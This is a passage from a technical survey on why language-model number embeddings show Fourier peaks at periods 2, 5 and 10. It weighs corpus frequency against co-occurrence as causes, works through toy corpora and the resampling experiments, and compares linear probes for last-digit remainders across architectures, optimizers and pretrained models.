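Some patterns receive dimensions without any support from co-occurrence. A small network learned to give the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so there were no correlations to learn from, yet the network's vectors contained a map. The network answered 98% of the questions correctly with its full vectors, 93% with only the vector directions that encode the coordinates, and 22% with those directions removed. A task can therefore make a pattern worth storing even when counts of word pairs would not predict it.

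### Allocation in large pretrained models

The comparisons with Gemma 2 2B test the leading components of one concept at a time. Karkada and colleagues did not calculate how many of the model's 2,304 dimensions the months should receive, or whether the overtone of the months should come before or after a pattern of the years.

Modell came closer to counting dimensions in a large model. The probe searched Llama 2-7b for readable patterns of release dates and US locations, one at a time, until its predictions on new examples were no better than guessing the average. The patterns became more readable over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Three location patterns were much more readable than the rest in every layer.

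For release dates, the pattern that a linear readout recovered most accurately was almost the year itself. Modell also rotated the first five patterns so that each covered a shorter period. At layer 16, a linear readout explained between 34% and 44% of the variation in each rotated pattern. The year therefore takes up several dimensions, but these scores measure how accurately each pattern can be read, not how much variance it has. Modell did not compare the scores with a prediction from counts.

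Bhalla and colleagues found that a few principal components were enough to describe each of their curves in Llama 3.1 8B. They define curves as being in superposition when the dimensions of all the curves add up to more than the width of the model. They did not measure this total, which would require a list of all the concepts the model represents.

Researchers could test the allocation rule directly without the complete list. They could choose several concepts, compute their eigenvalues from a training text, and predict the order in which the patterns should appear as models get wider. They could then check for that order in models of different widths trained on that text. None of these studies did this, so the evidence for the rule still comes from word embeddings and small networks.

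## Which periods appear in number representations

Whole numbers, like years, form an open line, so an exponential kernel would give them an open curve on which each faster wave has a smaller amplitude than the one before. A smooth kernel like this cannot explain the Fourier peaks at periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The best-supported explanation relies only on how often each number occurs in text.

### Measuring the spectrum

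Llama-3's single tokens for the numbers 0 to 999 give N = 1,000 static embeddings. To find how strongly they vary at a given period, take one entry of the vectors and list its values in order from 0 to 999. Multiply this list by a cosine wave that completes k oscillations over the whole range, and add up the products. Do the same with the matching sine wave. Then square the two sums, add them and divide by N. This gives the power of one entry, and adding up all the entries gives the spectrum:

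power(k) = (1/N) × Σⱼ [(Σₙ eⱼ(n) cos(2πkn/N))² + (Σₙ eⱼ(n) sin(2πkn/N))²]

Here eⱼ(n) is entry j of the vector for the number n. The period is 1,000/k, so the wave with period 10 has k = 100. The shortest period that can be detected using only whole numbers is 2, at k = 500.

Like the Gram matrix, the spectrum stays the same when all the vectors rotate together. But it sums power over all directions, so it does not show whether a wave takes up one dimension or two.

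### From GPT-2-XL to plain counts

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) computed such a spectrum for the numbers 0 to 520 in GPT-2-XL. They found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and similar patterns in other pretrained models.

They also trained the same network from random starting values on only addition questions. Its number embeddings had no such peaks, and it answered 94.4% of new questions correctly, compared with 99.7% for the pretrained version after fine-tuning. The difference was larger for the smaller GPT-2, which reached 54% from a random start. When the researchers gave it pretrained embeddings and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. The peaks therefore came from pretraining on ordinary text, and the embeddings that contained them helped the networks learn addition.

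In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the peaks in many more systems. They found them at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, which are state-space models rather than transformers. They also found them in word vectors computed with two older methods, GloVe and FastText.

The researchers then computed a spectrum from the training text alone, without the model. They replaced each number's vector with that number's share of all number tokens in the text. The resulting spectrum had peaks at the same periods.

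### How often people write round numbers

Linguists and psychologists studied these frequencies long before anyone looked for peaks in language models. *Numbers in Context* describes two early studies. In 1992, Dehaene and Mehler counted number words in about a million words of American English and found that 10, 20, 50 and 100 were unusually common for their size. In 2001, Jansen and Pollmann found a similar preference for round numbers after the word "about" in a year of articles from *The Times*.

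*The compositional nature of number concepts* (Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2025) measured the frequencies of the number words from 1 to 99 in books in six languages. Frequency fell roughly as 1/n², with spikes at round numbers. The pattern was nearly the same in every language and for numbers written in digits.

For English, they estimated how much each kind of divisibility adds to a number's frequency, allowing for its size. On their base-10 logarithmic scale, the effects correspond to these factors:

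| Divisible by | Effect on log frequency | Frequency multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.13 | 13 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| 7 | −0.01 | 1 |

The effects combine, so the factors for 5 and 2 also apply to a multiple of 10. The preference exists partly because people use round numbers for approximate amounts. The relative frequency of numbers ending in 0 or 5 was about 1.5 times as high after "about" as after "exactly".

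Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, examined 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus. The number 100 occurred 14,819 times, 99 occurred 881 times and 101 occurred 429 times. But in their statistical model, being a multiple of 5 added almost nothing once they accounted for other kinds of roundness, such as being a multiple of 10. This differs from the factor of 2.5 above, probably because their model covers all numbers up to a million, most of which have five or six digits. People may well prefer 35 to 34 without preferring 70,515 to 70,514. The estimates for 1 to 99 are more relevant to the numbers that have their own tokens, though they do not cover three-digit numbers.

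### A toy corpus of the numbers 0 to 99

A small invented corpus shows how a preference for round numbers leads to these periods. Every number from 0 to 99 starts with weight 1, multiples of 5 get 1 more, and multiples of 10 get another 2. Numbers ending in 0 therefore have weight 4, those ending in 5 have weight 2, and all others have weight 1.

To find the size of the transform at some period, multiply each weight by the value of the wave at that number and add the results. The three parts of the weights can be added up separately:

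- **The basic weight of 1.** Every wave is positive as much as it is negative over the range, so this part adds nothing.
- **The extra 1 for the 20 multiples of 5.** Cosine waves with periods 5 and 2.5 are at their maximum of 1 at every multiple of 5, so they gain 20. For all other waves, the contributions cancel. For example, the wave with period 10 is −1 at 5 and +1 at 10.
- **The extra 2 for the 10 multiples of 10.** Waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2 all equal 1 at every multiple of 10, so they each gain 2 × 10 = 20.

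| Period | From multiples of 5 | From multiples of 10 | Size of the transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 10/3 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| All other waves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The corpus has a peak at period 2 because every multiple of 10 is even. Even numbers do not have more weight in general, since 4 and 7 have the same weight. A peak at period 2 in a model is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned which numbers are even.

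The measured frequencies may also explain why 3 and 7 are not among the reported periods. Divisibility by 7 has no effect on a number's frequency, so it produces no peak. Divisibility by 3 has a small effect. If we use the factors in the table above and ignore the decline in frequency as numbers get larger, the wave with period 3 would have about a seventh of the amplitude of the wave with period 10. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so its peak would have about a fiftieth of the power. This estimate is an inference from the book frequencies, and neither Pajot and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues make it.

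The toy corpus predicts equally large peaks at periods 10 and 10/3, but Zhou and colleagues do not list 10/3 among the peaks in GPT-2-XL. The two peaks would be equal under any weights that depend only on whether a number is divisible by 2, 5 or 10. This is because multiplying every last digit by 3, modulo 10, turns one wave into the other, but keeps even digits even and leaves 0 and 5 unchanged, so the weights do not change.

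If the peak at 10/3 is smaller in language models, something besides divisibility must strengthen the slower wave. For example, the vectors may also reflect that 43 and 44 are close in value. The published lists are not enough to settle this, because they include only the most prominent peaks.

### How co-occurrence could produce the same periods

The peaks could also come from which numbers occur together. Suppose numbers that differ by a multiple of 10, such as 23 and 43, appear together more often than expected from their distance alone. The kernel would then have bumps at distances 10, 20, 30 and so on.

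The formula used for the months shows what such bumps do. To keep the calculation simple, place the numbers 0 to 99 on a loop, and let co-occurrence fall by a factor of 0.9 with each step, adding up every way round. Then add 0.1 to the kernel at distance 0 and at every multiple of 10:

| Oscillations over the range | Period | Eigenvalue, smooth kernel | Eigenvalue with bumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11.1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
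| 10 | 10 | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| 11 | 9.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

With the smooth kernel, the eigenvalues fall steadily and period 10 does not stand out. Together, the ten bumps of 0.1 add 1 to each of the eigenvalues at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, and nothing to the others. The toy corpus gives the same five periods, so a list of periods is not enough to tell which of the two causes produced them.

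Co-occurrence could also produce these periods without translation symmetry. Writers often put round numbers together, as in "20 or 30 people", but have less reason to write "23 or 33 people". If only multiples of 10 appear together unusually often, roundness acts like the yes-or-no attributes discussed earlier and adds a single dimension. The pattern in that dimension is high at multiples of 10 and low elsewhere, so it also has peaks at the five periods.

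### Resampling every number

Fu and colleagues separated the two explanations by changing the training text. They trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. For one of these models, they replaced every number token with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers in the text. After this change, 100 was as common as before but no more likely to appear near "percent" or near 200 than its overall frequency implied.

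The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained, and the whole spectrum looked much the same as before. Several milder changes also left it nearly unchanged:

| Change | What the model can still learn about a number |
|---|---|
| Draw every number token at random | Its frequency |
| Replace the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from other texts | Its frequency and which numbers tend to follow one another |
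| Prevent the model from seeing two numbers together | Its frequency and the words around it |
| Cut the text into windows of two tokens | Its frequency and its direct neighbours |

This is strong evidence that frequency alone can produce the peaks. The project page for *Convergent Evolution* therefore warns that a peak may reflect the training text and reveal little about what the model has learned.

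The older experiment with addition fits this explanation. Zhou and colleagues built their questions from every pair of numbers between 0 and 260, so round numbers were no more common than others. The network trained only on these questions had no peaks. But they did not present this as a test of frequency, and the task differed from ordinary text in many other ways.

The resampling leaves open whether co-occurrence contributes in ordinary text. Testing this would require a corpus that makes all numbers equally common while keeping the pattern of which words and numbers occur together. Fu and colleagues did not include such a corpus. However, they found the same peaks in models trained only on long sums, so a preference for round numbers is not the only possible cause.

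### What the normalized table leaves out

The result also shows a limit of predictions from M*. After resampling, each number n fills any number position with the same probability q(n), regardless of the neighbouring words. The probability P(n, j) of finding n next to a word j is therefore q(n) times the probability of finding any number next to j. The overall frequency P(n) also contains the factor q(n), so q(n) cancels in the ratio of P(n, j) to P(n)P(j).

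Apart from random fluctuations in the counts, every number would have the same row in M*, and centring would put all the numbers at a single point. A word embedding computed from M* should therefore lose its peaks in the resampled text, while the transformer keeps them. This follows from the formula, but nobody seems to have tested it.

For numbers, dividing by word frequency therefore removes the very information that was enough to produce the peaks in the transformer.

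Training should push a transformer to store how often each number appears, because each token's score is the inner product of the final activation and that token's unembedding vector. In the resampled text, wherever a number comes next, the best score for the number n is log q(n) plus a constant. The unembedding vectors must therefore vary with log frequency along at least one direction. In the transformers that Fu and colleagues trained, these vectors also serve as static embeddings, so the round-number pattern would appear in the embeddings' spectrum. This mechanism is plausible, but the resampling experiment does not test it directly.

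In ordinary text, co-occurrence may still add to the peaks. Fu and colleagues also computed word vectors from positive PMI, a version of PMI that sets negative entries to zero. This measure corrects for word frequency, much as M* does, but the vectors still had clear peaks. Round numbers could produce these peaks if they have distinctive neighbours. Frequency could also still have some effect, because rare numbers have more pairs that never occur, and all of these count as zero. Computing the same vectors from the resampled text would show how much co-occurrence and frequency each contribute.

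### How the helix got its periods

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods 2, 5 and 10 for their helix because the spectrum of GPT-J's activations had peaks there. They included 100 because the wave at that period was large and because people write numbers in base 10, though they were cautious about slow waves in general, since the spectrum had many of them. They did not derive any of these periods from word counts.

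The evidence for 100 as a true period is weaker than for the other three. The researchers fitted the helix to addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. Over this range, a wave with period 100 completes only one oscillation, so the fit cannot distinguish a pattern that repeats every hundred from a bent line, which the exponential kernel already predicts.

A preference for multiples of 100 could also contribute to this wave. But by the same argument as in the toy corpus, it would strengthen periods such as 50 and 25 equally, so it does not explain why the helix includes 100 but not those periods.

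The chosen periods have some independent support. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the neurons in GPT-J that matter most for addition and measured how their inputs vary with the numbers in the problem. The most common periods in these inputs were the same as those in the helix.

The helix also omits the periods 10/3 and 2.5, which could carry information about the last digit, even though 2.5 was one of the peaks in GPT-2-XL. Any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a constant plus nine waves: a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 10, 5, 10/3 and 2.5, and a single wave for period 2. The helix includes five of these nine waves.

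*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) follows Kantamneni and Tegmark in using only periods 10, 5 and 2, plus a constant, for the digits in a model that learned to multiply. These six terms reconstruct the model's final activations well, and the digits lie on a prism, with the even ones on one pentagon and the odd ones on the other. When several papers report the same periods, this is therefore partly because they use the same formula.

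### Has anyone derived the helix from counts?

None of these studies derives the whole helix from corpus counts. Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as an example of a sequence with two ends, but they tested their theory on months, years and US states. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* uses the text8 corpus, which spells out every digit and so has no separate word for 37. Fu and colleagues traced the peaks to frequency but did not predict the line or the sizes of the circles.

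How often each number appears could not by itself produce the circles. In the toy corpus, 3 and 7 have the same weight, so vectors computed from the weights are identical for the two numbers. On a circle with period 10, 3 and 7 lie at different angles. A circle needs a cosine and a sine wave of the same amplitude, and the toy corpus supplies only the cosine.

Bumps in the kernel would supply both the sine and cosine waves of each period, because the two waves have the same eigenvalue. Frequency can therefore explain the peaks, but a count-based explanation of the helix also needs co-occurrence. This conclusion is an inference from the formulas.

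The sizes of the circles would depend on the shape of the bumps. Narrow bumps, as in the table above, strengthen all five periods equally. If each bump also raised the distances one step to either side by half as much, the gains at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2 would be 1.81, 1.31, 0.69, 0.19 and 0 instead of 1 each. These gains match the helix more closely, since it has periods 10 and 5 but not 10/3 or 2.5. They also agree with the finding that waves with longer periods are larger in GPT-J's helix. But the gain at period 2 is 0, so the helix's period-2 wave would need another source, such as numbers that are both even or both odd appearing together more often.

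Researchers could check for such bumps by computing M* for the numbers 0 to 999 in a large corpus and averaging the entries at each distance, as they did for the months. They would also need to check whether the bumps remain without round numbers. If the bumps come only from pairs such as 20 and 30, the table has a roundness attribute instead of translation symmetry, and the formulas would not predict circles.

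## When a Fourier peak is not a usable number feature

A Fourier peak at period 10 suggests that a model groups numbers by their last digit. If it does, a linear probe should be able to read the last digit from a number's static embedding. Fu and colleagues tested this on several networks trained on the same text, all of which had the peak. For a transformer, the probe gave the right digit for about 87% of the numbers it had not been fitted on. For an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, the probe did no better than guessing.

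### What the power at period 10 measures

Numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by T form a residue class. For T = 10, the numbers from 0 to 999 form ten classes of 100, one for each last digit. The average of the vectors in a class is the class mean. Fu and colleagues proved that

Φ_T = N × S

Here Φ_T is the total power at period T and its overtones, N is how many numbers there are, and S is the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. For T = 10, the periods are 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, the same five as in the toy corpus. Each period except 2 counts twice, because the full transform contains a mirror image of each.

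The formula holds because a wave with one of these periods has the same value at 7, 17, 27 and every other number ending in 7. When we multiply the embeddings by the wave and add up the products, all members of a class get the same factor, so the result depends only on the sum of the embeddings in each class. Moving the embedding of 7 in one direction and that of 17 equally far in the opposite direction leaves the power unchanged, however far apart the two end up.

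A probe's accuracy also depends on the spread within each class. If this spread is much larger than the distances between the class means, the classes can overlap. The power at all other frequencies gives the total spread within classes, but not its direction.

### The same power with and without readable digits

To show how far power and readability can diverge, Fu and colleagues constructed an embedding with only one dimension:

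e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × floor(n/T)

For T = 10, n mod 10 is the last digit of n and floor(n/10) is n without its last digit, so with A = 1 the number 375 lies at 5 + 37B. The squared spread between class means is A²(T² − 1)/12 = 8.25, so the power Φ₁₀ for the numbers 0 to 999 is 8,250 regardless of B.

| B | Position of 375 | Power at period 10, compared with neighbouring frequencies | Best accuracy for the last digit |
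|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.37 | about 1,000,000 times | 100% |
| 1 | 42 | about 100 times | 10.9% |
| 10 | 375 | about equal | 10.9% |

With B = 0.01, all numbers ending in 5 lie between 5 and 5.99, so nine cuts separate the ten classes. With B = 1, the number 375 shares its position with others such as 384, 393 and 420. Most positions hold ten numbers, each with a different last digit. A linear probe divides the line into at most ten intervals and gives one answer for each, so it gets at most one number right per position. There are 109 positions, so it gets at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers right.

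With B = 10, the embedding is the ordinary number line. The power at period 10 is still 8,250, but it is no longer a peak. In general, the power at period T is about (AT/B)² times the power at neighbouring frequencies. The paper does not give this ratio, but it follows from the formula for the embedding.

The ratio matters because the paper's proof requires B to be greater than (T − 1)A. For T = 10, this makes the power at period 10 less than 1.25 times that of its neighbours. So although the proof shows that power can be large when the classes are unreadable, its examples have hardly any visible peak. The case B = 1 provides an example with a clear peak and accuracy near 10%.

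Whether a linear probe works depends on the direction of the spread. Suppose we put the two terms in separate dimensions, so that with B = 1 the number 375 lies at (5, 37). Apart from the constant term, the spectrum is the same as before. But a probe can now ignore the second coordinate and read the last digit of every number correctly. So even with the complete spectrum, we can't tell whether a linear probe will work.

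### When the class means are equal

The theorem also covers the opposite case, where Φ_T is zero. All class means then coincide, and Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can beat chance. That conclusion is correct for the probes they use, but too strong as a statement about accuracy.

Their probes are logistic regressions, trained to minimize a loss based on the probability assigned to the right answer. *LEACE* (2023), a paper about removing information from embeddings, proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if the class means are equal. The result covers all convex losses, which include the logistic loss but not the number of wrong answers.

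Suppose three even numbers lie at −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers at 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average 0, so a trained logistic probe gives every number a probability of one half. The rule "negative means even" gets four of the six right, but a logistic probe that followed it would have a higher loss because it would misclassify the points at 2 and −2, which are furthest from the threshold.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) gives a more extreme example of how loss and accuracy differ. A classifier that always gives the right answer a probability just above one half has 100% accuracy but almost the same loss as guessing. So a missing peak rules out a useful logistic probe but does not prove that the embeddings contain no information about remainders.

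### What the training text contributes

To find out what makes remainders readable, Fu and colleagues probed the transformers they had trained on ordinary and altered text. In these models, every number from 0 to 999 has its own token, whose embedding starts out random, so a readable remainder must come from training. This doesn't follow when a model receives numbers digit by digit. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports that a probe can read some remainders from an untrained network, because those remainders depend only on the last digits of the input.

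The researchers scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T). It is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect classification. They tested each probe on numbers left out of its fitting and averaged over 30 runs. The peaks stayed nearly the same under every change to training, but kappa for the last digit did not:

| Change to training | What it removes | Kappa for the last digit |
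|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | Some links between numbers | 77.2% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | Distant context | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | Most links between numbers | 53.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | All but nearby context | 51.7% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | All but the closest context | 47.4% |
| At most 1 number per segment | All links between numbers | 45.0% |
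| Windows of 2 tokens | Everything except direct neighbours | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped between texts | Links between numbers and the words around them | 28.8% |
| Every number drawn at random | Everything except frequency | chance |

Segments are stretches of text within which the model can use earlier tokens. The researchers put the boundaries halfway between numbers, so models limited to one number per segment still have some words on both sides of it. These models reached 45.0%, so a network can learn a good deal about a number's last digit from words alone. But the drop from 85.4% probably overstates the role of other numbers, because cutting the text between numbers also removes much of the surrounding wording.

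Swapping the numbers between texts keeps the number sequences instead. After this swap 28.8% remains, so the sequences also carry some information, but no single source accounts for the full score.

The segments and windows limit the context available to the model but don't change the text. A table of counts with a fixed window would therefore give the same prediction for eight of these ten models, whose scores range from 40.6% to 85.4%. A fairer prediction would use counts of only the pairs that occur together within the model's available context.

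For windows of two tokens, such a table would contain everything the model could learn from, because a two-token window shows only which token follows which. Counts of neighbouring tokens are therefore enough for a kappa of at least 40.6%. Two older methods scored lower with the same training text: word2vec reached 29.3%, and vectors computed from positive PMI reached 27.1%. Their lower scores are partly due to how they turn counts into vectors. Nobody seems to have tested vectors computed from M* in this way.

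### Other remainders in the same transformer

With unchanged text, kappa was 96.1% for odd versus even, 63.5% for remainders after division by 5, and near zero for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9. The score for 5 looks strangely low, because a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5. Converting the last-digit probe's answers to remainders would give a kappa of at least 83%.

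The likely reason is that the class means are equal. On a circle with period 10, the digits 3 and 8, which have the same remainder after division by 5, lie opposite each other, so their average is the centre. The same is true of 4 and 9. A linear probe for these remainders therefore can't use this circle and has to rely on waves with periods 5 and 2.5. Its score can be low because of the shape of the representation, even when the information is there.

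The kappa for predicting remainders after division by 4 was 34.9%. A probe that can only tell odd from even would be right half the time, for a kappa of 33%. The network had therefore learned little about these remainders beyond whether the number is even, although Fu and colleagues describe the score as nontrivial.

### What the network and its training contribute

Fu and colleagues also kept the text fixed and changed the network. They trained the transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 with two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, which are rules for adjusting a network's weights during training. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 update an internal state at each token, as an LSTM does, but their updates are simpler and linear.

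| Network | Kappa for the last digit with Muon | With AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |

Muon gives better scores for two of the networks and a slightly worse one for Mamba-2. In the Muon runs, AdamW still adjusted the embeddings, with the same learning rate as in the other runs, and Muon adjusted only the weight matrices in the rest of the network. The difference in the embeddings must therefore come from how the rest of the network learned to use them.

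The LSTM, trained with AdamW, stayed near chance for every remainder, with either 4 or 12 layers. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised kappa to 39% for the last digit and 85% for odd versus even. Transformers normally have these connections.

The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer. But even in the LSTM's best direction, the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them was about 100 times smaller than the transformer's. The LSTM's spread within classes was 8,569 times as large in its widest direction as in its narrowest, and residual connections reduced this factor to 1,048. These results fit the explanation that large variation within classes hides the periodic pattern.

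The theorem doesn't quite cover this case, however. Each embedding has 1,024 entries and there are only 1,000 numbers, so a linear classifier can normally fit any labels. With the LSTM's embeddings, a classifier fitted on 900 numbers fails on the other 100, whereas the theorem is about whether any linear classifier could fit all 1,000. The construction is therefore a model of what may go wrong in the LSTM, but the theorem does not prove that the LSTM's classes overlap.

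All these networks learned from the same text and developed much the same peaks, yet kappa ranged from about zero to 85.4%. Their corpus counts were identical, so a formula that uses only counts cannot predict this range. The counts determine the peaks, but whether the remainders become readable depends on the architecture and optimizer.

The text still limits what a model can learn, and here counts predict that limit correctly. When every number in the text is drawn at random, M* contains no information about the last digit, and the transformer trained on this text was at chance.

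Fu and colleagues also applied their probe to the frequency of each number and again found chance-level scores. This is much weaker evidence, because a frequency is a single number, so a ten-class probe could succeed only if frequencies happened to sort the numbers by last digit. Frequency also falls steeply as numbers get larger, which mixes the classes further. The transformer trained on randomly drawn numbers is a better test because it had 1,024 dimensions to arrange them in.

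### Do readable remainders help with arithmetic?

Fu and colleagues further trained the transformers, one trained on ordinary text and the other on randomly drawn numbers, on sums with six and nine digits. The text-trained model learned much faster. Both models had the peaks, but only the text-trained model had readable remainders, so the peaks alone cannot explain its advantage. However, it had also learned other things about numbers from ordinary text, and any of these could have helped.

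The older experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which pretrained embeddings helped GPT-2 learn addition, has a similar problem. Fu and colleagues measured a kappa of 99.9% for the last digit in GPT-2's embeddings, so these embeddings had both the peaks and readable remainders, and the experiment cannot show which mattered. Freezing embeddings that have only the peaks, such as the LSTM's, would be a cleaner comparison.

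Zhou and colleagues found more direct evidence that models use periodic patterns later in their calculations. They removed waves with periods of about 10 or less from the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers in a GPT-2-XL model fine-tuned on addition, and accuracy fell from 99.7% to 27.1%. When they removed these waves only from the attention layers, accuracy was 78.4% and the wrong answers were off by less than 6. The model still got the rough size of the sum right but often missed the last digit.

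Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, changed individual digits inside Llama 3 8B. They fitted a separate circle for each digit position and moved the activation to the opposite point on one circle, which should change that digit by 5. For example, changing the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. When asked to add 0 to the changed number, the model gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. About half of the answers were close to the intended number. The model evidently uses these circles, but it probably uses other representations of the number too.

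In other cases a readable pattern seems to have no effect. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined how several open models represent a count. Period-10 waves were readable near the end of each model, but rotating them changed the answer in at most 6 of 180 prompts, and never to the intended number. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, probes could read 89% of the quantities tested in arithmetic problems, but the directions for most pairs overlapped more than chance would explain, partly because those quantities depend on the same digits. A successful probe for one quantity may therefore be picking up another.

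A model can also do arithmetic without clear waves in its static embeddings. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found only a weak wave pattern in OLMo 2 32B, yet the model got 0.05% of additions wrong. In a small Llama 3 model, they adjusted the embeddings of four numbers that did not fit the pattern. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, so the pattern seems to help a model that relies on it.

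In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) report larger gains. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they moved its activations towards the wave pattern for the right one. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. But the intervention supplies the correct answer, so it shows only that the model can use an answer encoded this way. The model might not have reached the answer by itself, even with a clearer pattern.

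### Remainders in eight pretrained models

Fu and colleagues finally applied their linear probe to the static embeddings of eight pretrained models. The scores are kappa in per cent, for all numbers below 1,000 that have a single token:

| Model | Parameters | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 99.8 | −10.4 | 98.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 | 99.4 |
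| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 100.0 | 73.7 | 99.9 | −10.1 | −1.1 | 99.9 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7 billion | 100.0 | 48.5 | 100.0 | −8.1 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

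Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 are almost perfectly readable in every model. Those for 7 are at or near chance in seven of the models but reach 84.4% in DeepSeek-V3. Levy and Geva found a similar advantage for base 10 when they probed activations for digits in many bases. In Llama 3 8B, their probes got all the digits right for 91% of numbers in base 10, but usually for less than 20% in other bases.

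Most of the scores for 7 are below zero, which is worse than guessing. This could happen if the probe treats an unfamiliar number like its neighbours. Divided by 7, 375 leaves a different remainder from 374, 376, 365 and 385, so using the remainder of any of these for 375 gives the wrong answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* reports this kind of confusion in early layers, where its probes often mistook the last digit for a neighbouring one.

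A model can contain the information even when the score is near zero. Kadlčík and colleagues used a probe that compares each embedding with wave patterns for all the numbers from 0 to 999. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the probe identified every number except 0, 4, 977 and 999, although it had not been fitted on the number being tested. Once the number is known, its remainder after division by 7 follows. The linear probe fails because the numbers do not form seven separable groups.

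Number frequencies in the corpus give no reason to expect the DeepSeek-V3 result, since multiples of 7 are no more common than other numbers, and frequency alone doesn't make remainders readable anyway. A prediction from corpus counts would have to come from co-occurrence, with a pattern in M* that repeats every seven numbers. Calendar dates could contribute a little to such a pattern, since the Mondays in a month may fall on 3, 10, 17 and 24, but dates stop at 31. Nobody seems to have published number co-occurrence counts for the training text of DeepSeek-V3 or any of the other models.

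Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 are readable in every model, those for 3 in some of the larger models, and those for 7 only in the largest. Pajot and colleagues measured how divisibility affects the frequency of numbers in books, and the effects follow roughly the same order. This is a small hint that the habits that make some numbers more common may also influence which words and numbers appear together. But with so few remainders to compare, the match could easily be a coincidence.

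Size is another possible explanation, since DeepSeek-V3 has more than 80 times as many parameters as the next largest model. But DeepSeek-V3 also differs from the others in architecture and training text, and size alone does not explain why remainders after division by 3 are almost perfectly readable in Mamba-2.8B and much less so in the slightly larger Llama-3.2-3B. Counts from the training text could show whether DeepSeek-V3 had a period-7 pattern to learn from, but the controlled experiments suggest that such counts could not predict whether this network would turn the pattern into readable remainders.

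## Tokenization, word frequency and double meanings

A year such as 1935 is one word in the corpus counts, but Gemma 2 2B splits it into the four tokens 1, 9, 3 and 5. This mismatch can create patterns in the model that the counts do not predict, or hide patterns they predict. Differences in word frequency and words with several meanings can have the same effect, so comparing predicted and measured shapes requires controlling for all three.

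### Digits and name lengths

Karkada and colleagues recorded Gemma's activation at the last token of each prompt. The prompts for 1735, 1835 and 1935 all end in the tokens 3 and 5, so their activations are similar even though the years are a century apart. This explains the extra stripes in the Gram matrix.

One could mistake these stripes for a periodic pattern in the text because they resemble a kernel with a bump at every multiple of ten years. The activations could therefore show peaks at periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2 years even if the co-occurrence of years fell smoothly with the distance between them.

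A simple control is to average the activations of all years that end in the same digit and subtract this average from each year's activation. This removes the power at the five periods and leaves the slow waves almost unchanged, since each group of years covers the same centuries. But it also removes any real difference between round years and others.

Using a different model may not stop years from sharing their last token. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 as models that split numbers into single digits, and Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 as models with tokens for longer numbers. But *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) explains that GPT-style tokenizers cut numbers into groups of three digits from the left. They turn 1735 into 173 and 5, so all years ending in 5 still have the same last token.

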